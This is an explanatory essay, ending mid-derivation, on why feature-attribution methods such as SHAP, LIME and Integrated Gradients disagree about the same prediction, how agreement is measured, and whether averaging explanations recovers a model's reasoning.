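# When Explanations of the Same AI Prediction Disagree: What Ensembles of Explanations Can and Cannot Show About a Model's Reasoning

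## What an explanation ensemble is, and what ground truth would mean

An explanation ensemble is a set of explanations of the same prediction by a machine-learning model, either compared with one another or combined into one. People build these ensembles because the many methods for explaining a prediction often give different results.

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate how likely loan applicants are to default. The model puts one applicant's risk at 35%, against an average of 10%, and the bank refuses the loan. An analyst runs two standard explanation programs on the prediction. One attributes most of the extra risk to low income, the other to existing debt, so the applicant now has two answers about what to fix. This example is invented, but data scientists report similar cases. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed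 25 data scientists, one of whom recalled a loan denial where one explanation showed a bankruptcy counting towards the denial and another showed it counting against.

A *model* here is a function $f$ trained on past data. It takes an input $x$ and returns a number, the *prediction*. The input consists of *features* $x_1, \dots, x_d$, such as income and debt for a loan, pixels for an image, or words for a text. A *feature attribution* is a list of numbers, one for each feature's contribution to a single prediction. A number is positive if the feature raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. An *explainer* is a method that produces an attribution.

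### The explainers

Five explainers come up again and again in the literature, and they start from different ideas of what "contributed" means.

The simplest is the *gradient*, the slope of the prediction with respect to each feature at the input:

$$\phi_j = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied gradients to image classifiers. They reasoned that in a model that only multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, the weights show which features matter. Close to any one input, a complicated model behaves roughly like such a weighted sum, with the gradient as its weights. The gradient therefore measures how much a small change in each pixel would move the score, which is less than people often want to know. Suppose predicted risk climbs with debt up to $50,000 and then levels off. For an applicant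 who owes $80,000, the gradient for debt is zero, even if debt is the whole reason for the high score.

*Gradient times input* multiplies the slope by the feature's value, $\phi_j = x_j \cdot \partial f(x)/\partial x_j$. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) points out that this estimates how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope at the applicant's current value stays the same all the way down to zero, so the applicant with $80,000 of debt still gets a score of zero for that debt.

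*Integrated Gradients*, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with flat stretches by collecting slopes along a route. The user picks a reference input $x'$, and the method moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, adding up the gradients on the way:

$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

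In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line is usually close enough. A line from no debt to $80,000 crosses the range where risk climbs, so debt now gets credit. The method measures each feature's share of the change in the prediction along that line.

*SHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Start from the average prediction, the best guess about an applicant of whom nothing is known. Reveal the features one at a time and note how far each one moves the expected prediction. The size of each move depends on the order of revealing, so SHAP averages over all orders:

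$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The sum covers every set $S$ of features that leaves out $j$, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The number of such sets doubles with every added feature, so programs usually approximate the sum.

Calculating $v(S)$ also requires choosing how to fill in the unknown features. One can use values typical of applicants who share the known features, or values drawn from the data regardless of the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods agree only when the features are independent. Income and debt are surely not independent, so the name SHAP covers at least two explainers.

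*LIME*, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the model's insides. It makes many altered copies of the input with random parts switched off (words removed from a text, patches of an image greyed out) and runs the model on each copy. Then it fits a small linear model $g$ to the results, giving more weight to copies that stay close to the original. The fit minimises

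$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ the record of which parts are on or off, and $\pi_x(z)$ the weight for closeness. A cap on the number of features keeps $g$ readable. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. They measure the effect of a part's presence, in the neighbourhood of the input, as well as a short linear formula can express it.

### Baselines, completeness and linearity

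All of these except the plain gradient compare the input with a *baseline*, the reference input or set of inputs against which an explainer measures a feature's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by arguing that when people blame something for an outcome, they compare what happened with a case where that cause was absent.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced Integrated Gradients, suggests an all-black image as the baseline for a picture because it represents the absence of objects, but concedes that an image of pure noise does this equally well. Choosing a baseline for a loan application is harder. An applicant with zero income is very unusual rather than neutral. The baseline could instead be the average applicant or the typical applicant whom the bank accepts. Each choice makes a different comparison, and changing only the baseline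 can change an attribution. Integrated Gradients usually uses a single input as its baseline, while SHAP uses a whole distribution, often the training data, so an analyst who runs both on their usual settings changes the baseline as well as the method.

Two properties of explainers matter for what disagreement can mean, and Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give exact definitions of both. An explainer is *complete* if its attributions always sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction:

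$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

where $\mu$ is the baseline distribution. If the average applicant is the bank's point of comparison, a complete explainer has exactly 25 percentage points to hand out. It may give 20 to income and 5 to debt, or 5 to income and 20 to debt; both lists pass. Completeness fixes the total and leaves the split open.

An explainer is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, its explanation of each feature depends only on that feature's function. (Sundararajan and colleagues use the word for a related rule about adding two models.) Bilodeau and colleagues class Integrated Gradients and SHAP as both complete and linear. For SHAP, this requires the version that fills in unknown features regardless of the known ones. The gradient is linear but not complete, and LIME's coefficients need not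 add up exactly either.

If a model is a sum of single-feature functions $f_j$, the two properties together require that feature $j$ receive $f_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $f_j$ over the baseline. Two complete and linear explainers with the same baseline can therefore disagree only where features interact, for instance if debt raises risk almost only for applicants with low incomes. Part of the 25 points then belongs to the combination of debt and income, and a list with one number per feature cannot show that part separately.

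### Two kinds of ensemble

A *method ensemble* keeps one model fixed and varies the explainer, or the settings of one explainer. The analyst at the bank has a method ensemble with two members. Since the model is the same, any disagreement must come from different definitions of a contribution, different baselines, or chance. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant can return different lists. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that weighting the copies by closeness made LIME fairly robust to this noise, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

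A *model ensemble* applies one explainer to several separately trained models. Here explanations can disagree because the models themselves may compute different things. If income and debt are correlated in the bank's records, one training run may produce a model that relies on income, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on debt. Statisticians call the set of models that predict about equally well, while possibly using different features, the *Rashomon set*. The impossibility proof for feature rankings in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) assumes little more than that such models exist.

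The two kinds are easy to confuse because both produce attributions that don't match. But in a model ensemble, two contradictory attributions can each be right about its own model, though only one of those models refused the loan.

### Three things called ground truth

We would like to check the explanations in either kind of ensemble against the right answer. Researchers have used "ground truth" and similar phrases to mean at least three things.

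Ground truth for an explanation of a model should mean what the model actually computed for the given input. An explanation is *faithful* if its claim about the model is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process.

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still be wrong about the world. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes a well-known case in which models were trained on medical records to predict deaths from pneumonia. In those records, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals knew they were at higher risk and treated them faster. A model can learn this pattern and predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. An explanation that reports this would be faithful to the model, even though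 it would be terrible medical advice.

Explanations can also be judged by whether people find them plausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, yet LIME attributed one of its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. If the explanation was faithful, it was useful because nobody would accept these words as good reasons. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful.

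Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it. They also describe an imaginary explainer that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who used it would make better decisions because they could tell from the highlights which predictions to trust, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked. On their view, people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

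### Why the full record is not enough

The bank owns the model, so it can print every weight and, for this applicant, log every multiplication and addition between the input and the 35%.

Part of the trouble is the size of neural networks. Camburu remarks that the full chain of functions inside one would explain any prediction but be of no use to a human. Lundberg and Lee likewise begin by observing that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a simpler stand-in.

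The trouble remains even when the model is tiny. Camburu imagines a program that scores film reviews using four rules, applied in order. It returns 0.9 if the text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. A review that calls a film "good" and then "nice" scores 0.7. In one sense the word "good" didn't matter, because the program never reached the rule for it and deleting the word changes nothing. In another sense it did, because if someone deletes "nice", the score falls to 0.6 rather than 0 only because "good" is there. Two people can read the whole program, agree on every step, and still disagree about whether "good" mattered. The answer depends on both what the program did and what it would have done under some change to the input, and somebody has to choose the change.

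An explanation is therefore faithful only relative to a particular claim. The gradient is the correct slope at the input, so it is faithful as a statement about slopes, but the same numbers may be badly wrong as an answer to an applicant who asks why the bank said no. Krishna and colleagues also observe that a list of true feature importances is typically unavailable for the large models on which people use explainers in practice.

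Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation simplifies and so loses information, so for some inputs it will depart from what the model did. They want researchers to stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and which inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this view from them.

### Four positions

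There are four main positions on how to interpret explanations that disagree. The first is that disagreement is error, which averaging the explanations reduces. The second is that the explainers measure different things, so attributions that differ may all be correct. The third is that disagreement comes from the Rashomon set, a group of models that perform equally well but use different features, and that an explanation should report the spread across them. The fourth is that attributions are the wrong tool for many purposes, and that people should state a definite question about the model's behaviour and test the model on it directly.

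## How often explanations disagree, and how practitioners choose between them

How much the choice between these positions matters depends on how often explanations disagree and what they disagree about. An analyst could accept two explainers that give the same main reasons and differ only on minor ones. To measure disagreement, Krishna and colleagues first asked 25 data scientists in interviews what they would count as disagreement.

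The interviewees worked at three American companies in technology and finance. Twenty-two said they almost always run several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree. Krishna and colleagues recruited them through groups and mailing lists for explainable machine learning, so they may well notice disagreement more than most analysts do.

Of the 25 practitioners, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information they use, 19 looked at whether a feature counted for or against the prediction, 18 looked at the order among the top features, and 16 compared particular features, such as salary and credit score. Hardly anyone compared the numbers themselves, since 24 thought that values from different explainers are not comparable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) explains that its SHAP values are in units of probability,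 while its LIME coefficients are per standard deviation of the feature. Rankings can be compared directly, but to compare sizes, one has to convert each number into a share of its own list's total.

### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The table gives two invented explanations for the bank's loan applicant. Explanation A is complete, so its numbers add up to the applicant's 25 extra percentage points of risk. Explanation B lists coefficients, as LIME does. The ranks are by size, ignoring sign.

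| Feature | A: points | A: rank | B: coefficient | B: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +14 | 1 | +0.08 | 4 |
| Debt | +7 | 2 | +0.30 | 1 |
| Number of credit cards | +5 | 3 | −0.12 | 3 |
| Age | −2 | 4 | −0.20 | 2 |
| Time in current job | +1 | 5 | +0.02 | 5 |

Four of the measures look only at the top $k$ features of each explanation. *Feature agreement* is the share of them that the two explanations have in common:

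$$\frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{k}$$

where $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the two sets of top features. With $k = 3$, A has income, debt and credit cards, while B has debt, age and credit cards. They share two of three, so feature agreement is 0.67.

*Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Credit cards are third in both, but debt is second in A and first in B, so the score drops to 0.33. *Sign agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both explanations. Only debt does, so the score is again 0.33. *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same sign. No feature has both, so the score is 0.

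The other two measures apply to any set of $n$ features that the user cares about, here all five. *Rank correlation* is Spearman's coefficient,

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between feature $j$'s two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The squared differences in the table add up to 14, so $r_s$ is 0.3. *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Five features make ten pairs, of which six match, so the score is 0.6. Random orders would score 0.5 on average.

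The same two lists therefore score from 0 to 0.67, depending on the measure. The score also depends on $k$. Feature agreement is 0 at $k = 1$, because A ranks income first and B ranks debt first, and 1 at $k = 5$, because both sets then contain every feature. A single agreement figure tells the reader very little without the measure and the value of $k$.

### Results on tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues used four datasets, six models and six explainers, which make 15 pairs of explainers. The explainers were the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP (an approximation of SHAP that works on any model) and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many points around the input. For explainers that rely on random samples, they either added samples until the result barely changed or used far more than earlier work recommends, so sampling noise can't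 account for much of what they found.

Krishna and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial algorithm, would rate a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending as low or high. The dataset has seven features for each of 4,937 defendants. In the version of the study published in 2024, they report that 14 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. For those defendants, the features that one explainer ranked higher tended to be ranked lower by the other. A pair's average correlation across all defendants could still be positive.

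The top-$k$ scores on COMPAS need careful reading because chance agreement is high. Krishna and colleagues set $k$ to 5 out of 7 features, and two random sets of five overlap by 71% on average, so a feature agreement of 0.8 would be only a little better than chance. Their cut-off for non-trivial disagreement, below 75%, is also close to the chance level.

The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but pairs across these two groups disagreed more. The split follows the formulas, since only the gradient and SmoothGrad give unscaled slopes. If the explainers were all noisy attempts at the same list, there would be no obvious reason for this split.

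Scores were much lower on text. The model was a network that sorts sentences from news articles into four topics. Its features were words, and $k$ was 11, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was under 0.1 for most pairs of explainers. Matching exact ranks is hard in a sentence of about 44 words, where random orders would score about 0.02. But feature agreement, which ignores rank, was also poor. Even the gradient and gradient times input, one of the better pairs, shared only 61% of their top words.

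Krishna and colleagues also tried a more lenient version of rank agreement that gives partial credit for near misses. Under this version, the two loan explanations would score 0.56 instead of 0.33. On COMPAS, such lenient measures showed slightly less disagreement. The number of features does not seem to be the main cause of disagreement either. Across four tabular datasets with between 7 and 128 features, rank correlations did not change drastically, although LIME and KernelSHAP agreed less with the other explainers on the largest dataset.

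On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001, which is almost no correlation. But LIME and KernelSHAP ranked whole regions of each picture, and the gradient-based explainers ranked single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of these units may greatly affect agreement. That seems likely, but they didn't test any pair of explainers at both sizes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the unit from the effect of the explainer.

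### Measurements before and since

Researchers had earlier compared explainers for a different purpose, to judge whether a particular method was faithful. Many language models contain *attention weights*, which set how much each word contributes at a given step. In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued against treating these weights as an explanation, partly because they correlated weakly with established explainers. Others then began to present better agreement with such explainers as evidence that a new method was faithful.

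*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the established explainers agree with each other. It ran LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares the activity inside a network with its activity on a baseline) and two approximations of SHAP on 500 test examples from each of five text datasets. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of feature pairs that two explanations rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order. For the two loan explanations, tau would be 0.6 minus 0.4, or 0.2.

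The average tau between explainers was 0.27. It was 0.43 for an older kind of network that reads text word by word, and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots. A tau of 0.11 means that two explainers put about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On film reviews, LIME and Integrated Gradients had a tau of 0.65 for the older network and about 0.1 for DistilBERT, though the two models were almost equally accurate (87% and 89%). The two approximations of SHAP, which people often treat as one method, had an average tau of only 0.28 with each other.

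Krishna and colleagues likewise found similar or stronger disagreement for neural networks than for logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model, and suggest that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity. Recent medical studies don't fit this well. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features, depending on the model and the stage of disease. Average overlap was lowest for logistic regression (2.5 of 5) and highest for a random forest, which combines many decision trees (4 of 5). *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models* reports a rank correlation between SHAP and LIME of 0.83 for a random forest but only 0.24 for a single decision tree, a far simpler model. The study compared LIME's explanations of selected predictions with SHAP's overall ranking,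 so some of the gap may reflect differences between individual cases and an average.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared SHAP and LIME in credit scoring, the setting of the bank example. They trained a model on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications and ranked its 17 input features by overall importance, using SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50. The two rankings shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME's most important feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

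Pratama and Tseng conclude that the two explainers agree on which features matter but disagree on their order. The explainers share eight of their top ten features, but two random rankings of 17 features would share about six. For the order of those eight, Pratama and Tseng report a tau of 0.43, which could easily be chance with so few features ($p = 0.18$). This figure excludes home ownership, the feature the explainers disagree on most, because SHAP ranked it outside the top ten. Some of the mismatch may also come from using different numbers of applicants. Still, changing the explainer seems to have mattered more than changing the model, since SHAP rankings for the system's five component models had an average pairwise tau of 0.78.

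Pratama and Tseng's system averages the SHAP and LIME scores and passes the top four features to a language model, which writes the explanation. They had expected the average to be more robust than either explainer alone, but after seeing the rankings, they called the averaged order an artefact of how they had rescaled the scores.

In other studies, agreement between methods ranges from almost none to near-perfect. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one feature's values reduces a model's accuracy. The highest rank correlation between any two of them was 0.11. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME named the same top three features in the same order. No single rate of disagreement applies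 across studies, so analysts have to measure it for their own model and data.

### Comparisons that leave out the model

The heart failure study treats the match as strong evidence that these three features are the core predictors. But like Kendall's tau, each of the six measures is calculated from two attributions alone, without the model $f$. If the bank's model had relied on income and both explainers had attributed its prediction to debt, all six scores could still be a perfect 1.

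Low scores are just as hard to interpret. One or both explanations may be wrong, or both may be correct answers to different questions. Sarpong and Commey argue that both are usually correct, because the gradient and KernelSHAP compute different quantities and it would be strange if they agreed. Krishna and colleagues, however, think explainers are more likely to produce different false explanations when the model is complex. Their data show that the explanations differ, but can't show that any of them is false.

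Analysts can measure how much explanations vary by chance. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* runs each explainer with different random seeds and uses the variation between runs as a baseline for judging every other change. If LIME differs from SHAP no more than it differs from itself between runs, chance could account for the disagreement. A larger difference suggests another cause, but this comparison doesn't identify it.

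Neely and colleagues concluded in 2021 that, without an independent ground truth, rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar. They advised researchers to stop evaluating explanation methods by how much they agree with each other. They added that a ranking may capture so little of a model's behaviour that many different rankings are equally faithful.

### How practitioners choose

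People who need an explanation still have to pick one. Krishna and colleagues ran an online study with 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. About half of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network's predictions, which the researchers had picked for their high disagreement. In 68% of their answers, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They then said which one they would rely on, or that it depended.

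Participants chose KernelSHAP in about two thirds of the disagreements in which it was an option, and gradient times input in 7%. Their reasons had little to do with the network in question. In 33% of cases, they preferred an explainer for its theory or because it was published more recently. In 32%, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. In 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP are the tools to use for tabular data, often without giving a further reason.

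Participants answered "it depends" 38% of the time. In one of the more careful of these answers, a participant pointed out that the two explainers should be interpreted differently, so the choice depends on whether one wants to compare a defendant with a baseline or to understand the model's behaviour close to that defendant. Another participant would have combined the two explanations.

The study is also the source of the much-quoted figure that 86% of practitioners settle disagreements by ad hoc rules or don't know how to settle them. That figure is 12 out of 14 people, a small group that was not sampled to represent the profession. Of the study's 25 participants, 20 had used explainers in their work, 19 of those answered the questions about daily practice, and 14 of those said they encountered disagreements. Seven of the 14 used personal rules, such as picking a favourite explainer or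 the one with the best-documented software. Five had no way to decide, and one of them hoped the research community would "provide some guidance". The other two suggested measuring faithfulness, but *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* notes that faithfulness measures also give inconsistent results.

Some researchers want to help people examine a disagreement before settling it. *XALIGN* (2026) proposes a visual tool for comparing explanations of the same model, on the view that their differences offer insight into its behaviour.

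Some researchers defend choosing by intuition. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians' views of hospital software that predicts patients' risks. They concluded that differences between explanations are not a problem in themselves, as long as the explanations are consistent with the clinicians' reasoning. Choosing explanations by this standard may well help clinicians accept the software, but it is a risky way to find out what a model computed, because it filters out surprising explanations, including those that would reveal a fault. Someone who used it on the newsgroup classifier would probably have rejected the explanation that attributed its prediction to "Posting" and "Host".

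## First position: disagreement is error, and combining explanations reduces it

Choosing between two explanations by intuition means discarding one. One participant in the online study by Krishna and colleagues would have combined them instead, and researchers have been developing ways to do this since at least 2019. They treat explanation methods as imperfect instruments that all measure the same thing, like several thermometers in one room. On this view, differences between the readings are error, and the average is more reliable than any single reading.

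Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, begin with the faults of individual explainers for image classifiers. The plain gradient gives noisy heatmaps, SmoothGrad can highlight mainly one detail, such as a bird's beak, and Grad-CAM, which works from a network's later layers, gives only coarse patches. Because the faults differ, averaging the explanations should keep what they have in common and cancel much of the rest. Engineers have long averaged several models' predictions for the same reason.

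Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* that some popular explainers, such as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, already combine many gradients into one explanation, so averaging is not entirely new. They also doubt that any one explainer is best for every prediction. When they used an optimiser to set the weights of seven explainers, the weight for most of them ranged from about 0 to about 1 between images, and the explainers with the most weight differed between networks. On this view, a bank that used the same explainer for every prediction would often be using the wrong one.

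### The error decomposition

Rieger and Hansen support this intuition with a short proof. They assume that a prediction has one true explanation, a list $\phi^*$ of the correct contribution of every feature. A method ensemble of $J$ explainers returns the lists $\phi^{(1)}, \dots, \phi^{(J)}$, whose mean is $\bar\phi$. The error of explainer $j$ is $\|\phi^{(j)} - \phi^*\|^2$, the sum of squared differences between its list and the true one over all features.

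The first step is to split each explainer's distance from the truth into two legs, one from the explainer to the mean and one from the mean to the truth:

$$\phi^{(j)} - \phi^* = (\phi^{(j)} - \bar\phi) + (\bar\phi - \phi^*)$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$\|\phi^{(j)} - \phi^*\|^2 = \|\phi^{(j)} - \bar\phi\|^2 + \|\bar\phi - \phi^*\|^2 + 2\,(\phi^{(j)} - \bar\phi)\cdot(\bar\phi - \phi^*)$$

Now average over the explainers. In the last term, $\bar\phi - \phi^*$ is the same for all of them, and the deviations $\phi^{(j)} - \bar\phi$ add up to zero because $\bar\phi$ is their mean. The last term therefore vanishes:

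$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|\phi^{(j)} - \phi^*\|^2 = \|\bar\phi - \phi^*\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|\phi^{(j)} - \bar\phi\|^2$$

The left side is the members' average error, and the right side is the error of their mean plus their spread around that mean. Because the spread can't be negative, the mean's error is never larger than the members' average error, and it is smaller whenever the members disagree.

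Suppose three explainers attribute 4, 7 and 13 percentage points of risk to the loan applicant's debt. The mean of these estimates is 8 and their variance is 14. If the true contribution is 10, their squared errors are 36, 9 and 9, which average 18. That average equals the mean's squared error, 4, plus the variance, 14. Here the mean is closer to the true contribution than any of the three estimates.

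If the true contribution is 13, the squared errors are 81, 36 and 0, which average 39. The mean's squared error is now 25, and adding the spread of 14 gives 39. The mean's error is still below the explainers' average, as the proof guarantees, but the mean is less accurate than the explainer that gave 13, which was exactly right. The analyst sees 4, 7 and 13 in both cases, with the same spread, and so cannot use the spread to detect an error that most of the explainers share.

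The proof also assumes that a true explanation, $\phi^*$, exists, which Rieger and Hansen openly acknowledge is a hypothesis. Assuming a true outcome is harmless for ensembles of predictions, because everyone can eventually see whether the borrower repays or defaults, but no later event reveals how much debt truly contributed to the prediction.

The assumption is still reasonable for some ensembles. Each run of LIME is a noisy estimate of the coefficients it would return with unlimited altered copies, so averaging many runs brings the analyst closer to those coefficients. But I find it hard to name a quantity that the mean of a gradient and a SHAP value would estimate, because the gradient is a slope and the SHAP value is a share of the applicant's 25 extra points.

 

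### A test on photographs

Before averaging, Rieger and Hansen rescale every heatmap so that its values add up to one. This reflects their assumption that all the explainers are equally good. They then combine the heatmaps in two ways. The first is the plain mean. The second lowers the score of pixels on which the explainers disagree:

$$\frac{\bar\phi_i}{\sigma_i + \epsilon}$$

$\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of pixel $i$'s scores across the explainers, and the constant $\epsilon$ keeps the division stable. Rieger and Hansen set $\epsilon$ to ten times the average $\sigma$, so the penalty is mild, and a pixel with average disagreement loses about 9% of the score it would have if all the explainers agreed.

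They tested both versions on five image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The test divides a photograph into segments and blanks them out one at a time, starting with those the explanation ranks highest. The faster the classifier's output falls, the higher the explanation scores. The ensemble's five members were the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that filters out negative signals as they pass back through the network. The table gives the published scores and the members' average, calculated from those scores.

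| Classifier | Average member | Best member | Plain mean | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 76.9 | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| Xception | 73.8 | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| Inception | 76.5 | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| VGG19 | 83.1 | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| ResNet50 | 77.9 | 80.9 (Guided Backpropagation) | 80.9 | 81.0 |

These results are better than the proof guarantees, since the plain mean beat even the best member on four classifiers and tied with it on ResNet50. The best member also varied across classifiers, which supports the argument against picking a single member.

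The decomposition implies that the mean beats the best member exactly when the spread is larger than the best member's lead over the average member. Averaging should therefore help most when the explainers are about equally good. The gains on the five classifiers follow this pattern. On ResNet101, where Grad-CAM led the average member by less than a point, the plain mean gained 3.3 points over Grad-CAM. On ResNet50, where Guided Backpropagation led by three points, the mean gained nothing over it. The other three classifiers fall in between, in the expected order. The formula is only a rough guide here, because there are few classifiers and the blanking score is not a squared error.

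On small images of handwritten digits, the aggregates only matched the best single explainers. Rieger and Hansen suspect that there is less uncertainty for averaging to remove in simpler tasks.

They also found that the mean is harder to manipulate. They altered 100 photographs to push the explanation towards a chosen target. The explanation's correlation with the target rose by 0.54 for a mean of three explainers and by 0.74 to 0.82 for single explainers. They attribute this to smoothing, because a change that strongly affects one explainer often affects another much less. This is probably the most practical argument for averaging, and it holds even if no true explanation exists.

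### The average member and the best member

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, extend the guarantee from the plain mean to other mixtures and from error to stability. They use *convex combinations*, weighted averages whose weights are never negative and add up to 1. They measure stability by *sensitivity*, the amount by which an explanation changes between similar inputs that get the same prediction. For two explainers with weights $w$ and $1-w$, they prove that

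$$\text{sensitivity}(\text{mixture}) \le w \cdot \text{sensitivity}(1) + (1-w)\cdot \text{sensitivity}(2)$$

Bhatt and colleagues' inequality doesn't support their conclusion that the mixture is at most as sensitive as any of the explainers alone. If one explainer has a sensitivity of 0.1 and the other 0.9, an equal mixture could have a sensitivity of up to 0.5, five times that of the steadier explainer. They make a similar mistake about error, proving that the mean does at least as well as the average member but writing that it does better than one explainer alone.

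Decker and colleagues measured the sensitivity of seven explainers on VGG16, another image classifier, using 500 ImageNet photographs. The explainers' scores averaged about 0.81, where lower is better. The plain mean of their explanations did much better, at 0.596, but Guided Backpropagation alone scored 0.515. On four of the five networks in the experiment, at least one explainer was less sensitive than the plain mean.

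On some properties, an average of several explanations can be worse than its members are on average. Bhatt and colleagues call an explanation complex if it spreads importance over many features, which they measure by entropy. Suppose one explainer attributes a loan decision entirely to income and another attributes it entirely to debt. Each explanation is as simple as possible. Their mean gives half the importance to each feature, which neither explainer did, and is the most complex explanation that two features allow. To avoid this, Bhatt and colleagues designed two procedures that search mixtures of the explanations for a simpler one. On one image of a handwritten digit, the better procedure found a mixture with a complexity of 3.21, compared with 3.69 for the simplest single explanation.

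To improve stability, they go further and propose building the explanation of one case from the SHAP explanations of its nearest neighbours in the training data, with closer neighbours counting for more. Average sensitivity fell on all three of their datasets, for instance from 0.47 to 0.31 on hospital records. But the loan applicant's explanation would then be assembled from other people's. The formula uses the applicant's own data only to find the neighbours, so the result could miss whatever the model did differently in this case.

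### Choosing the weights

If some explainers are better than others, the better ones should get more weight. Decker and colleagues choose the weights separately for each prediction, so that the combined explanation scores as well as possible on a measure the user picks.

One of their measures is *infidelity*. It blurs a random part $I$ of the picture and records the drop in the prediction, $\Delta(I)$. If the attribution is right, the scores of the blurred pixels should add up to this drop. The miss of explainer $i$ is the difference:

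$$e_i(I) = \sum_{p \in I} \phi^{(i)}_p - \Delta(I)$$

Because the weights $\omega_i$ add up to 1, the mixture's miss is the weighted average of the members' misses. Its average squared miss is then

$$Q(\omega) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\Big(\sum_i \omega_i e_i(I)\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_{i,k} \omega_i\,\omega_k\, \mathbb{E}_I\big[e_i(I)\,e_k(I)\big]$$

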